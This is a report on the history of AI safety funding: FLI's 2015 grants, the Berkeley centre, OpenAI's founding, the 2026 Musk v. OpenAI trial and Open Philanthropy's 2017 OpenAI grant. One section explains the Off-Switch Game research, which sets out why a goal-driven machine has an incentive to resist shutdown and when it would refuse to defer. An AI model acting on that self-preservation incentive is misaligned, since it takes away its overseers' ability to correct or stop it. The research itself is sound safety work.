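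According to Tallinn, the plan failed once OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and xAI. People and ideas move between the labs so easily that nobody stays far ahead, and a company that slows down alone drops out of the race while the others carry on. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong *Book review* disputes this, arguing that much of the book's own evidence suggests Musk and Altman started it, for reasons that had little to do with competition from China. If Mallaby is right, Hassabis's plan was hopeless from the start, and investors who counted on it misjudged how other ambitious people would react to a lab that looked likely to win.

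### What Tallinn meant by "Plan A failed"

Tallinn told Semafor in the spring of 2023 that "Plan A failed." The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, and the labs he had funded did not sign it. He complained of a "dissonance" between leaders' private concern and their public avoidance of any step that would address the problem.

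This is a narrower claim than saying that his investments had done harm. Tallinn had wanted people who shared his fears to run the leading labs, and to a large extent they did, but sharing his fears did not make them stop. By then he wanted governments to limit the computing power anyone could use to train a new model. Such a limit would bind every lab at once and would not depend on having a friend on the board.

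He still held most of this view when he spoke to Hsu three years later. He said he doubted he could make a company do something it did not want to do. He had spent some time trying to persuade legislators, had made little progress with the current American administration, and was turning to building public demand for rules. He was also less sure of the value of safety work in general. "Sign uncertainties are everywhere," he said, partly because much of the technical research by people worried about AI had ended up helping to make AI more capable.

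Tallinn was somewhat more hopeful about the companies. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei had both called for some kind of slowdown, which is close to the public step he had found missing in 2023. Anthropic had then held back the general release of Mythos, a model that could break into a wide range of software. Tallinn called this the first serious counterexample to his belief that AI companies would not restrain themselves. When Hsu asked whether he had used his position as an investor to bring it about, he said, "Not directly."

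## Grants to university researchers and students

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, an all-volunteer charity, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute invited researchers to compete for about $6 million of it. Open Philanthropy saw the resulting grants as the first set explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety.

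### The 2015 competition

Nearly 300 applicants sent in proposals. Expert reviewers cut the list in a first round, and a panel met in late June to choose among the finalists. Max Tegmark announced the 37 winning teams on 1 July in *And the winners are…* (2015). They would share about $7 million over three years.

Open Philanthropy provided part of that money. Its staff reviewed the first-round applications with Amodei's help and decided that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded, so they recommended adding $1,186,000. They also hoped that the prospect of a contribution would give them a say in the process, and it did. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants.

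The terms put some applicants off. The institute capped overheads at 15% and told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason, and that this might help explain why so few winning projects dealt with deep learning. In hindsight, this looks like the competition's most damaging flaw.

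The grants varied a lot in size and subject. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reported $1.5 million for an AI research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, and $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". AI Impacts, a small forecasting project, received $49,310, which Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, expected to cover a part-time researcher for about a year. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, received about $340,000. He and Paul Christiano, who later worked on human feedback at OpenAI, each led one of several projects on how an AI system could learn what people value.

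### What the competition achieved

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is the fullest assessment, but it is hardly independent, because Daniel Dewey, who made many of its judgements, had helped to run the competition before Open Philanthropy hired him. The winners had by then produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) likewise cited "scores of scientific papers". These totals are weak evidence of what the money changed, because they include papers that the same people would have written anyway.

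Open Philanthropy tried to work out what its contribution had changed. About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line when it decided to contribute. After a year, six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. But Open Philanthropy had become less sure that all eight would have gone unfunded without its money. In 2015 it had thought it very unlikely that the competition would have funded them otherwise. Two years later it found it plausible that the panel would have funded some of them by reducing other grants.

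Dewey thought four projects in the whole competition were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising and probably would not have happened without the competition. Eight grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and they might well have done similar work without a grant. Dewey had low confidence in these judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

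Open Philanthropy also became more worried about relabelling. For example, a researcher who already works on image recognition in bad weather can add a paragraph about AI safety to a proposal and continue the same work. The funder believes it is supporting a new safety project, but only the source of funding has changed.

The competition may have had a larger effect by influencing government funding. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic computer science, contacted Russell partly because of an open letter that the Future of Life Institute had published. Russell then pressed for the foundation to include similar language in one of its own calls for proposals. Such influence could be worth far more than $7 million, but Open Philanthropy did not know whether the competition, and not just the letter, had contributed to it.

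### The Berkeley centre

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger academic grant, $5,555,550 over five years, to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Russell. He is a co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, and Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar rank who was as focused on the risks of AI. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of computer science and give interested students a place to study it.

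There was a stronger case that this grant made a difference than there had been for the competition. Russell had three other sources of money, worth about $2.1 million in all, but most of it was already committed and some was spread over ten years. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funding. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7–10 million, and Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the decision. The government might have paid for the centre, but probably would not have, since Open Philanthropy considered those grants very competitive.

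Unusually, Open Philanthropy wrote down a forecast, giving a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers. These are sensible criteria for whether a new institution has established itself, but a centre could meet them without making any AI system safer.

The funder was evidently satisfied, because in 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over another five years. There were smaller grants as well:

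- $200,000 for graduate students and postdocs, listed in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*
- $705,000 from Open Philanthropy through a partner charity, partly to hire machine-learning researchers
- $500,000 for interns' stipends, software and computing, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships*

With the founding grant, these come to about $18.9 million, somewhat more than Open Philanthropy gave MIRI between 2016 and 2020.

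### The off-switch game

Some of the centre's founding researchers worked on how to build a machine that lets people switch it off, a problem MIRI had also studied. As Russell has pointed out, a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then no longer achieve the goal.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It can take a proposed action at once, bypassing the off switch; shut itself down, for a payoff of zero; or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

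Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot waits, and the human knows which case is real, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by 4 if it leaves the switch alone, even though its only goal is good results for her.

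Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than its other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot believes the action could turn out either good or bad. In that case the robot loses nothing by waiting and learns something about what the human wants from her decision. This improved on a 2015 attempt by Soares and others, which adjusted the machine's goal directly and could at best make it indifferent between disabling the switch and shutting itself down.

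The result weakens when people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the right call with probability *q*, whether the robot's action is good or bad. In the example, waiting is then worth 10*q* − 4, which is better than acting at once only if *q* is above 0.6. If the robot were 95% sure that its action was good, it would defer only to someone who was right more than 95% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modeled a more realistic human, who errs less often when more is at stake, and found the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. Sometimes the robot should refuse to defer, as in their example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

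This is a neat explanation of why a machine might usefully doubt its own goals. But it assumes the robot already wants what is best for the human, and nobody knows how to guarantee that, which is most of the alignment problem. It also offers little protection against a machine that is confident and wrong. Other researchers picked up the idea, as academic funders hope they will. For instance, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast it in the standard form for games where one player lacks information. In this version, chance first sets the value of the robot's action, and only the human learns it.

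### Oxford and the doctoral students

Bostrom's institute at Oxford worked on a wider range of subjects than the Berkeley centre. In a quarterly update, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) listed four areas: technical AI safety, the politics and strategy of AI, biological risks, and "macrostrategy", the study of which considerations matter most for humanity's long-run future. Its publications that quarter included a paper by Bostrom on what happens when AI developers share their work openly. The institute also passed on money, including $8,700 that kept AI Impacts running until the competition grant began.

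The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in 2024. Donors to a university centre benefit from the university's prestige, but they also depend on the university to keep housing the centre. The institute's former staff and Nick Bostrom's writing are most of what remains of it. Their influence is easier to find in people's accounts of their careers than in any list of results.

Open Philanthropy also funded fellowships for doctoral students. Students admitted to leading computer science departments usually have stipends already, so a fellowship may only change who pays them. It helps AI safety if it frees a student to choose a safety topic over the work the supervisor's other grants would have required, or introduces the student to others who care about the subject. Both seem plausible, though students can relabel their existing work as safety research as easily as professors can.

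### How much the field grew

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand in 2025. 80,000 Hours is a careers charity that does field-building itself, so it benefits if the growth looks large and deliberate.

A more detailed tally of AI safety organisations gives about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, of whom roughly 600 did technical research. Its compiler found organisations through web searches and guessed each one's headcount from its website. This method misses academics who work on safety outside these organisations. The tally also undercounts the Berkeley centre, listing 10 people when one of its staff would have said 18. It overcounts elsewhere, including 25 people at a Cambridge centre where an employee thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

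Counts of papers also show strong growth. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. These figures depend heavily on the definition of safety given to the models, and they leave out work published only online, as much of the field's work is. Silva, a critic of the field, thinks it has drawn attention away from the harm AI already does. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics.

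Universities still do a large share of AI safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 438 papers on safety and reliability from the academic institutions it covered and 255 from the companies between January 2020 and March 2025, after splitting the credit for joint papers. These topics made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers (20%) than of the universities' (14%), though companies can choose what to publish.

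The timing of the field's growth does not settle how much of it the early grants caused. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that publications rose from 2016, the year after the competition, but attributed part of the rise to the spread of deep learning. The number of organisations and staff grew slowly until about 2020 and then much faster, as language models became impressive. An optimist can reply that field-building should produce such a delay, since a student who started a doctorate in 2016 would finish around 2021. A rough guess is that language models would have created a sizeable safety field in any case, and that the early grants meant it had some experienced people and a few established research problems when the newcomers arrived.

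In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked about causes more directly. It surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about the four most important influences on their careers. Asya Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. University student groups were named most often, by 25%, and 80,000 Hours was next with 20%. Yudkowsky's writing was named by 11% and Bostrom's by 4%, while nine people named the Oxford institute.

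Bergal's list of common influences includes neither the 2015 competition nor the Berkeley centre, which weakens the case that prestigious academic grants built the field. A reading group may have recruited more people than a professor's laboratory. However, the survey may understate the effect of the academic grants, because a funder chose the respondents and professors who took up safety in mid-career may be underrepresented among them. It also left out people who encountered the same influences but went on to do something else, which makes every programme look more effective than it was.

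Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, about 21 times what the whole 2015 competition paid out. Some of the claims about such programmes are hard to reconcile. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached over 7,000 people since 2021, and 80,000 Hours says that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in the field. If the field had only a little over 1,000 people in 2025, either most of them have taken a BlueDot course or, as seems much more likely, the two figures are based on different definitions of an AI safety job.

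### Where the trainees went

Critics of field-building accept that it trained people but object to what some of them did next. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) describes the charge that such programmes drive AI progress by encouraging talented people who end up working on capabilities. Kidd, who helps lead MATS, a fellowship that pairs trainees with experienced safety researchers, called this and similar concerns real and important.

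The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey, found 78% of respondents working on alignment and 1.4% on capabilities. But only 72 people replied, 46% of those asked, so the 1.4% was one person. A correction added that two more alumni in capabilities jobs had replied too late to be counted. One of the three gave their job as "Pretraining team at Anthropic". Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and improving it directly advances capabilities. MATS's later career data showed relatively more alumni in capabilities jobs, about one for every eight in safety jobs.

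*Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers more programmes. Christopher Clay reviewed 647 profiles of alumni from nine fellowships and found that around 80% were still in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. His sample included only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, whom he estimated to be a third to a half of all alumni. People who have left the field have less reason to mention it. If he found half of the alumni and everyone he missed had left, the true figure would be 40%, which is surely too pessimistic but cannot be ruled out with this data.

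Chris Clay estimated, in reply to a commenter, that 4.5%, or around 30 people, had gone to frontier labs, not counting those on the labs' safety teams. He said he had used no formal definition of working in AI safety and had been "eyeballing it a bit".

Defenders of the programmes point out that far more people work on capabilities than on safety, so each extra person matters less to capabilities. If 20,000 people worked on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and 80 of 100 trainees went into safety and 5 into capabilities, the safety field would grow by 8% and the capabilities field by 0.025%. Some of the five would probably have joined a lab without the fellowship.

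This argument is fairly strong if people are interchangeable, but 80,000 Hours itself stresses that the best people in a field achieve far more than their peers. One exceptional researcher at a lab could outweigh many average ones, and selective fellowships exist to find such people. The argument also assumes that the work of the 80 who stay in safety does not end up mainly advancing capabilities.

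The older data may also be a poor guide to future outcomes. Two field-building organisations estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, almost twice the number of people the field employed in 2025. Safety organisations are unlikely to hire most of them, and AI companies have plenty of money to hire the rest.

There is much less evidence on whether people who join the labs make them more cautious. Bergal tells the story of Gabe, who arrived at Harvard as a student, joined a weekly dinner about existential risk, and ran the university's AI safety group before several people persuaded him to join OpenAI. Bergal counts him among people doing high-impact work. A critic could use the story to argue that a funder's money trains recruits for the very company the funder is worried about. Deciding between these views would require knowing what Gabe did at OpenAI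 and who would otherwise have had the job, which surveys of job titles don't record.

Amodei's career raises the same question on a much larger scale. In 2017, Open Philanthropy thought its part in the competition might have been good for his engagement with AI safety, but was not confident. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

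## Elon Musk's donations and the founding of OpenAI

OpenAI opened as a charity on 11 December 2015, five months after the Future of Life Institute announced the winners of its competition. Musk became co-chair of the new laboratory, which planned to build advanced AI itself. He gave it about $38 million, nearly four times what he had given the institute. A decade later, he and his co-founders were in court over how OpenAI had used that money.

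### A counterweight to Google

OpenAI began with an email that Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, sent to Musk in May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He imagined a Manhattan Project for AI that would hire many of the top fifty researchers. A month later he proposed a board of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

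Altman was applying the idea of replaceability to a whole technology. On this reasoning, if Google would build AGI anyway, a second lab would add little danger and might do the job better. Musk needed little persuading. In a February 2016 email made public through his later lawsuit, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that if it won, the result would be "one mind to rule the world".

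So the founders mainly feared that one company, or one man, would control AGI, whereas Yudkowsky feared that nobody would. A second lab is a sensible response to a monopoly, but it does nothing by itself to keep AGI under human control, and it makes losing control more likely if it causes both labs to rush. Much of the disagreement about OpenAI is about which of these dangers is greater.

In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) said that a charity, which didn't need to earn a return, could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Charity status also helped with hiring, and co-founder Greg Brockman later called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". Musk, however, was less attached to the structure. Three weeks before the launch, he told Altman that an ordinary company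 with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better, because Altman's plan to pay a charity's staff partly in Y Combinator shares muddied their incentives.

### The billion dollars

OpenAI announced that its backers had committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. The backers included Musk, Altman, Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to name a much larger figure to avoid sounding "hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever the others didn't give.

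OpenAI (2024) put the charity's total donations at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, or roughly an eighth of the headline figure. If the second sum includes all of Open Philanthropy's $30 million, then Musk and Open Philanthropy, who were both worried about AI, together gave about half of the money. The total was only about half of what DeepMind spent in 2016 alone, according to an estimate that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, later sent to Musk.

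Musk's main contribution may not have been money. He offered to phone any recruit who was hesitating, and said the lab was his "absolute top priority". DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, and the day after the launch OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each, to $275,000. The first measurable effect of the new competition was higher pay for researchers. In 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk that the charity had succeeded because both he and Altman were part of it, though they were trying to persuade him to stay at the time.

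By late 2017, someone else could replace Musk's money, at least for a while. When he withheld funding during an argument, Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. The effect of losing Musk's money in 2015 is less certain. Altman knew plenty of rich people and had a smaller plan ready, so some version of the lab would probably have opened, but it might have struggled to outbid Google for Sutskever.

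### The case against a second lab

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay about OpenAI's promise to share its results. He argued that if everyone has access to the latest designs, the most careless group in the world sets the pace. If each group able to build a dangerous system has a 10% chance of being reckless enough to switch it on, the chance that at least one of five such groups does so is about 41%, assuming they decide independently.

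Alexander accepted that openness could be worth this risk if AI improved slowly and remained easy to control, since nobody could then dominate everyone else by being the only one to have it. But he thought openness would be a terrible policy if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone could react.

A correspondent sent Musk the essay in January 2016, and he forwarded it to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the result, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." When OpenAI quoted the exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had agreed to secrecy, the main text of its post ended the quotation just before the remark about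 recruitment.

This concedes most of Alexander's point about the long run but keeps the promise of openness as a way to hire people. The launch statement had hinted at the reservation. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the statement with the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends at "possible", without "safely".

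Brockman also answered that many AI systems of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. This might work against a criminal with an ordinary system, but it would not help if all the systems shared a flaw or if one became far more capable than the rest.

In 2017 Ben Hoffman (the essayist who criticised the price of Open Philanthropy's board seat, not the donor Reid Hoffman) objected to the lab's existence as well as its openness in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that if OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence, it would make an arms race more likely and take away the lead that gave DeepMind time to check its work. Each lab might then skip checks because it trusted itself more than its rival.

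He thought the research probably did not lead towards superintelligence, in which case OpenAI would do harm by drawing money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from groups like MIRI. He had discussed the subject with many people concerned about AI risk, and none would defend the original plan as their own opinion.

Several commenters thought he had misread the field. Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large AI laboratories before OpenAI existed, so OpenAI could not have started a two-sided race. One commenter, Andrew Schreiber, argued that AlphaGo had done far more damage by humiliating Go champions in countries where the game matters, which gave Asian governments a reason to invest. Another pointed out that researchers who ignored MIRI might listen to the same safety ideas from a lab doing impressive work.

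The possibility Hoffman thought less likely came true. OpenAI's research led to much more capable AI, and the safety field grew instead of running short of resources. His commenters were right that OpenAI was one of many AI labs in 2017, which limits how much of the race it could have caused just by existing. Still, a lab founded to reach AGI before Google threatened DeepMind more directly than a corporate research department with a vague mission statement would have.

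The founders' emails support him on this. In 2016 Musk wanted a "high sense of urgency" and something significant within six to nine months. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that to build *safe* AGI, OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. In January 2018 Brockman insisted that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". He also believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years, but nearly nine years later nobody has solved it.

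That same month, Karpathy, who had moved to Tesla by then, warned that OpenAI might be making things worse if it kept publishing but could not seriously compete with Google, because Google could copy any advance and apply it with far more computing power.

### From charity to company

By then the cost of competing had undone the original structure. In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, and Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would eventually need billions of dollars a year, more than they thought a charity could raise.

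Musk seems to have agreed. Brockman reported him saying that a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might not be any longer. According to OpenAI, he set up a public benefit corporation in September 2017, a type of company that can earn profits for shareholders but also has a stated public purpose.

Musk, Sutskever and Brockman fell out over who would control OpenAI. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, though he said his control would shrink quickly as others joined. Sutskever and Brockman replied that they had founded OpenAI to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk told them to leave or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would pay nothing more until they committed to stay, because otherwise he would be a fool giving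 them "free funding" for a start-up.

The others agreed to keep OpenAI a charity. According to Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's, Altman told her that Karnofsky had disliked the for-profit plan and might give much more if they dropped it. By her account, Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment.

The agreement did not last. In January 2018 Musk said OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and then argued for attaching it to Tesla. He left the board in February. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company inside the charity and capped what investors could earn. Altman had earlier considered a cap of 50 times the investment, or $500 million on an investment of $10 million.

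Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). That is about 340 times what Musk gave and roughly 100 times what all the donors gave combined. In 2025 OpenAI turned the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the charity the OpenAI Foundation, which remained formally in charge.

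### The 2026 trial

Musk sued in 2024, a year after launching his own AI company, xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust, a legal duty to use a gift for the purpose the donor intended. He wanted up to $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm, the removal of both men and a reversal of the 2025 conversion. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

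A central question at trial was whether Musk's $38 million in donations came with conditions. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that the donations had created a trust and that the for-profit business had breached it. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, replied that no document or testimony showed any restriction on the gifts. The emails support each side a little. Musk's ultimatum in September 2017 suggests that he thought he was funding a nonprofit and would not have funded a start-up. But he had suggested an ordinary company before OpenAI's launch, and two years after the launch he tried to create one under his own control.

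Musk doesn't appear to have secured anything as formal as DeepMind's agreement with Google, which at least put a condition in writing. He relied on his board seat and his ability to stop donating. He later left the board, and withholding donations mattered less once OpenAI could raise money from Microsoft.

The trial produced unusually direct evidence about motives, much of it unflattering. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. In 2017, he and Sutskever had admitted to Musk that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years was driving their decisions and had kept them from pushing back sooner on control. They had also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman testified that Musk wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death. Musk's lawyers listed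 companies that dealt with OpenAI and in which Altman held a stake.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, doubted that anyone involved was acting out of concern for humanity. "It's power," he said in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*.

The founders' concerns about safety seem to have been at least partly sincere. Altman and Musk discussed safety privately months before they had a lab to promote, and people can sincerely fear an AI dictatorship while wanting to be the one who prevents it. Each founder worried about the wrong person controlling AGI, and by 2017 some of them had begun to suspect each other. That should have alarmed any donor relying on the founders' good intentions, even if they were all sincere.

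The trial did much less to settle whether OpenAI had made AI safer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers.

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had filed his suit too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to a donor.

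Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes a post in which he called the ruling a precedent for looting charities. As of early December 2026, no public report of a decision on an appeal had appeared. Until a court takes up the question, donors will not know how far a charity can restructure itself after making such promises.

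### The charity's money

However, the charity that Musk helped to fund is now one of the richest in the world. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it put the Foundation's stake at about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion. The stake is probably worth more now, since the company's valuation had reached $852 billion by the time of the verdict.

The Foundation has pledged $25 billion for medical research and "AI resilience", its name for reducing the risks that AI creates. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money. Bret Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* set a target of at least $1 billion within a year across all its programmes. That minimum is less than 1% of what the Foundation's stake was worth in 2025.

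| Purpose | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Community groups, first round | $40.5 million | Awarded in December 2025 |
| Community groups, second round | $9.5 million | Announced in 2026 |
| Life sciences | $100 million | Announced in April 2026 |
| AI resilience | Over $130 million | Close to final when the Foundation described it |
| Medical research and AI resilience | $25 billion | Pledged without a timetable |

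The community grants, described in the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, went to local organisations and had little to do with AI safety. The resilience money is more relevant. Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides that programme into protection against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models themselves. Zaremba gave no figure for model safety, and the grants were not yet final, so the Foundation had not shown that it had paid out anything for AI safety in the narrow sense. If model safety received a quarter of the $130 million, it would get about $32 million, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's whole grant to OpenAI.

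Such sums could soon make the Foundation one of the largest funders of AI safety, but an awkward one, because its wealth depends on the value of OpenAI and Zaremba, who runs the programme, co-founded the company. A group that tests OpenAI's models with the Foundation's money would have to be willing to publish results that make its funder poorer.

Molo objected at trial that the Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before and now mostly made grants instead of doing AI research. He compared OpenAI's defence to a bank robber pointing out how much money he had left in the vault. For a donor in Musk's original position, though, whether OpenAI made a catastrophe more likely matters more than the size of the endowment. If OpenAI has noticeably raised that risk, a few billion dollars for safety research may not make up for it. If Google would have built the same systems on much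 the same schedule, the Foundation's money could be the largest difference the early donors made.

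## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI

In March 2017, about fifteen months after OpenAI began operating, Open Philanthropy announced that it would give the lab $30 million. The grant was sixty times the size of Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI and came with a seat on OpenAI's board.

### What the money was meant to buy

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered $10 million a year for three years as general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work. Karnofsky would also join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) acknowledged that OpenAI was mostly working on advancing the state of the art in AI, so the grant probably went largely to work on capabilities.

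Open Philanthropy expected the money to do some good by itself, but the case for the grant depended on the partnership. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, though a smaller company, Vicarious, published too little for Open Philanthropy to be sure. It expected such labs to become essential places for safety researchers to work, especially if progress moved from universities to industry. It thought they could also make AI safety respectable and influence policy if transformative AI seemed near. Because DeepMind already belonged to Google, a donor could realistically get a board seat only at OpenAI.

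Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He wanted to encourage alignment research where there was promising work to do, serious analysis of future policy problems, and "high-quality basic research". The last goal is ambiguous, because basic research at a lab like OpenAI often makes AI more capable.

Open Philanthropy knew the size of the grant would surprise people. It called a full explanation "prohibitively difficult" but gave several reasons, starting with its willingness to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It also found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, and thought a close relationship with a leading lab would be useful in more situations than any single line of research. It usually disliked providing too much of a group's budget, but this was less of a worry at OpenAI, which had other donors. Based on OpenAI's later totals, the grant made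 up roughly 22% of all donations to its nonprofit.

Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it thought its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important in that case. If there was a 10% chance of AI arriving that soon with OpenAI among the labs building it, a board seat could be worth $30 million even if it was nearly worthless in the other 90% of cases, because it would give a cautious person some influence where the stakes were highest.

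But the possible harm is also greatest if AI is coming soon and OpenAI is one of the labs building it, because any money that helps OpenAI move faster then shortens the little time left. Open Philanthropy counted OpenAI's future importance as a reason for the grant without asking whether it was also a reason for caution. Its published case doesn't discuss the risk of speeding up AI.

Open Philanthropy listed Scott Alexander's essay against making AI open among its sources, and said it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly. OpenAI had since published material closer to Open Philanthropy's own view, and Open Philanthropy was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". It had thought about the danger of sharing powerful AI too widely, but apparently much less about the danger of building it too soon. This fits Karnofsky's statement a year earlier that he expected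 progress in AI to be good on balance.

### Friends and advisers

At the end of its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, later thanked Daniela for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco, where the two men first met.

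Karnofsky's conditions for tolerating such ties were disclosure and a serious search for counterarguments. Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties. It also consulted other labs and safety organisations before recommending the grant, but it published none of their objections, if they had any. For MIRI's $500,000 grant, it had asked a dozen people to review research papers and then described their doubts at length. Readers could not tell whether it had done as much work on OpenAI in private.

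Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the two most important labs based "in large part" on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff also read Open Philanthropy's account of the grant before publication. Funders commonly extend this courtesy to grantees, but it doesn't encourage frankness about them.

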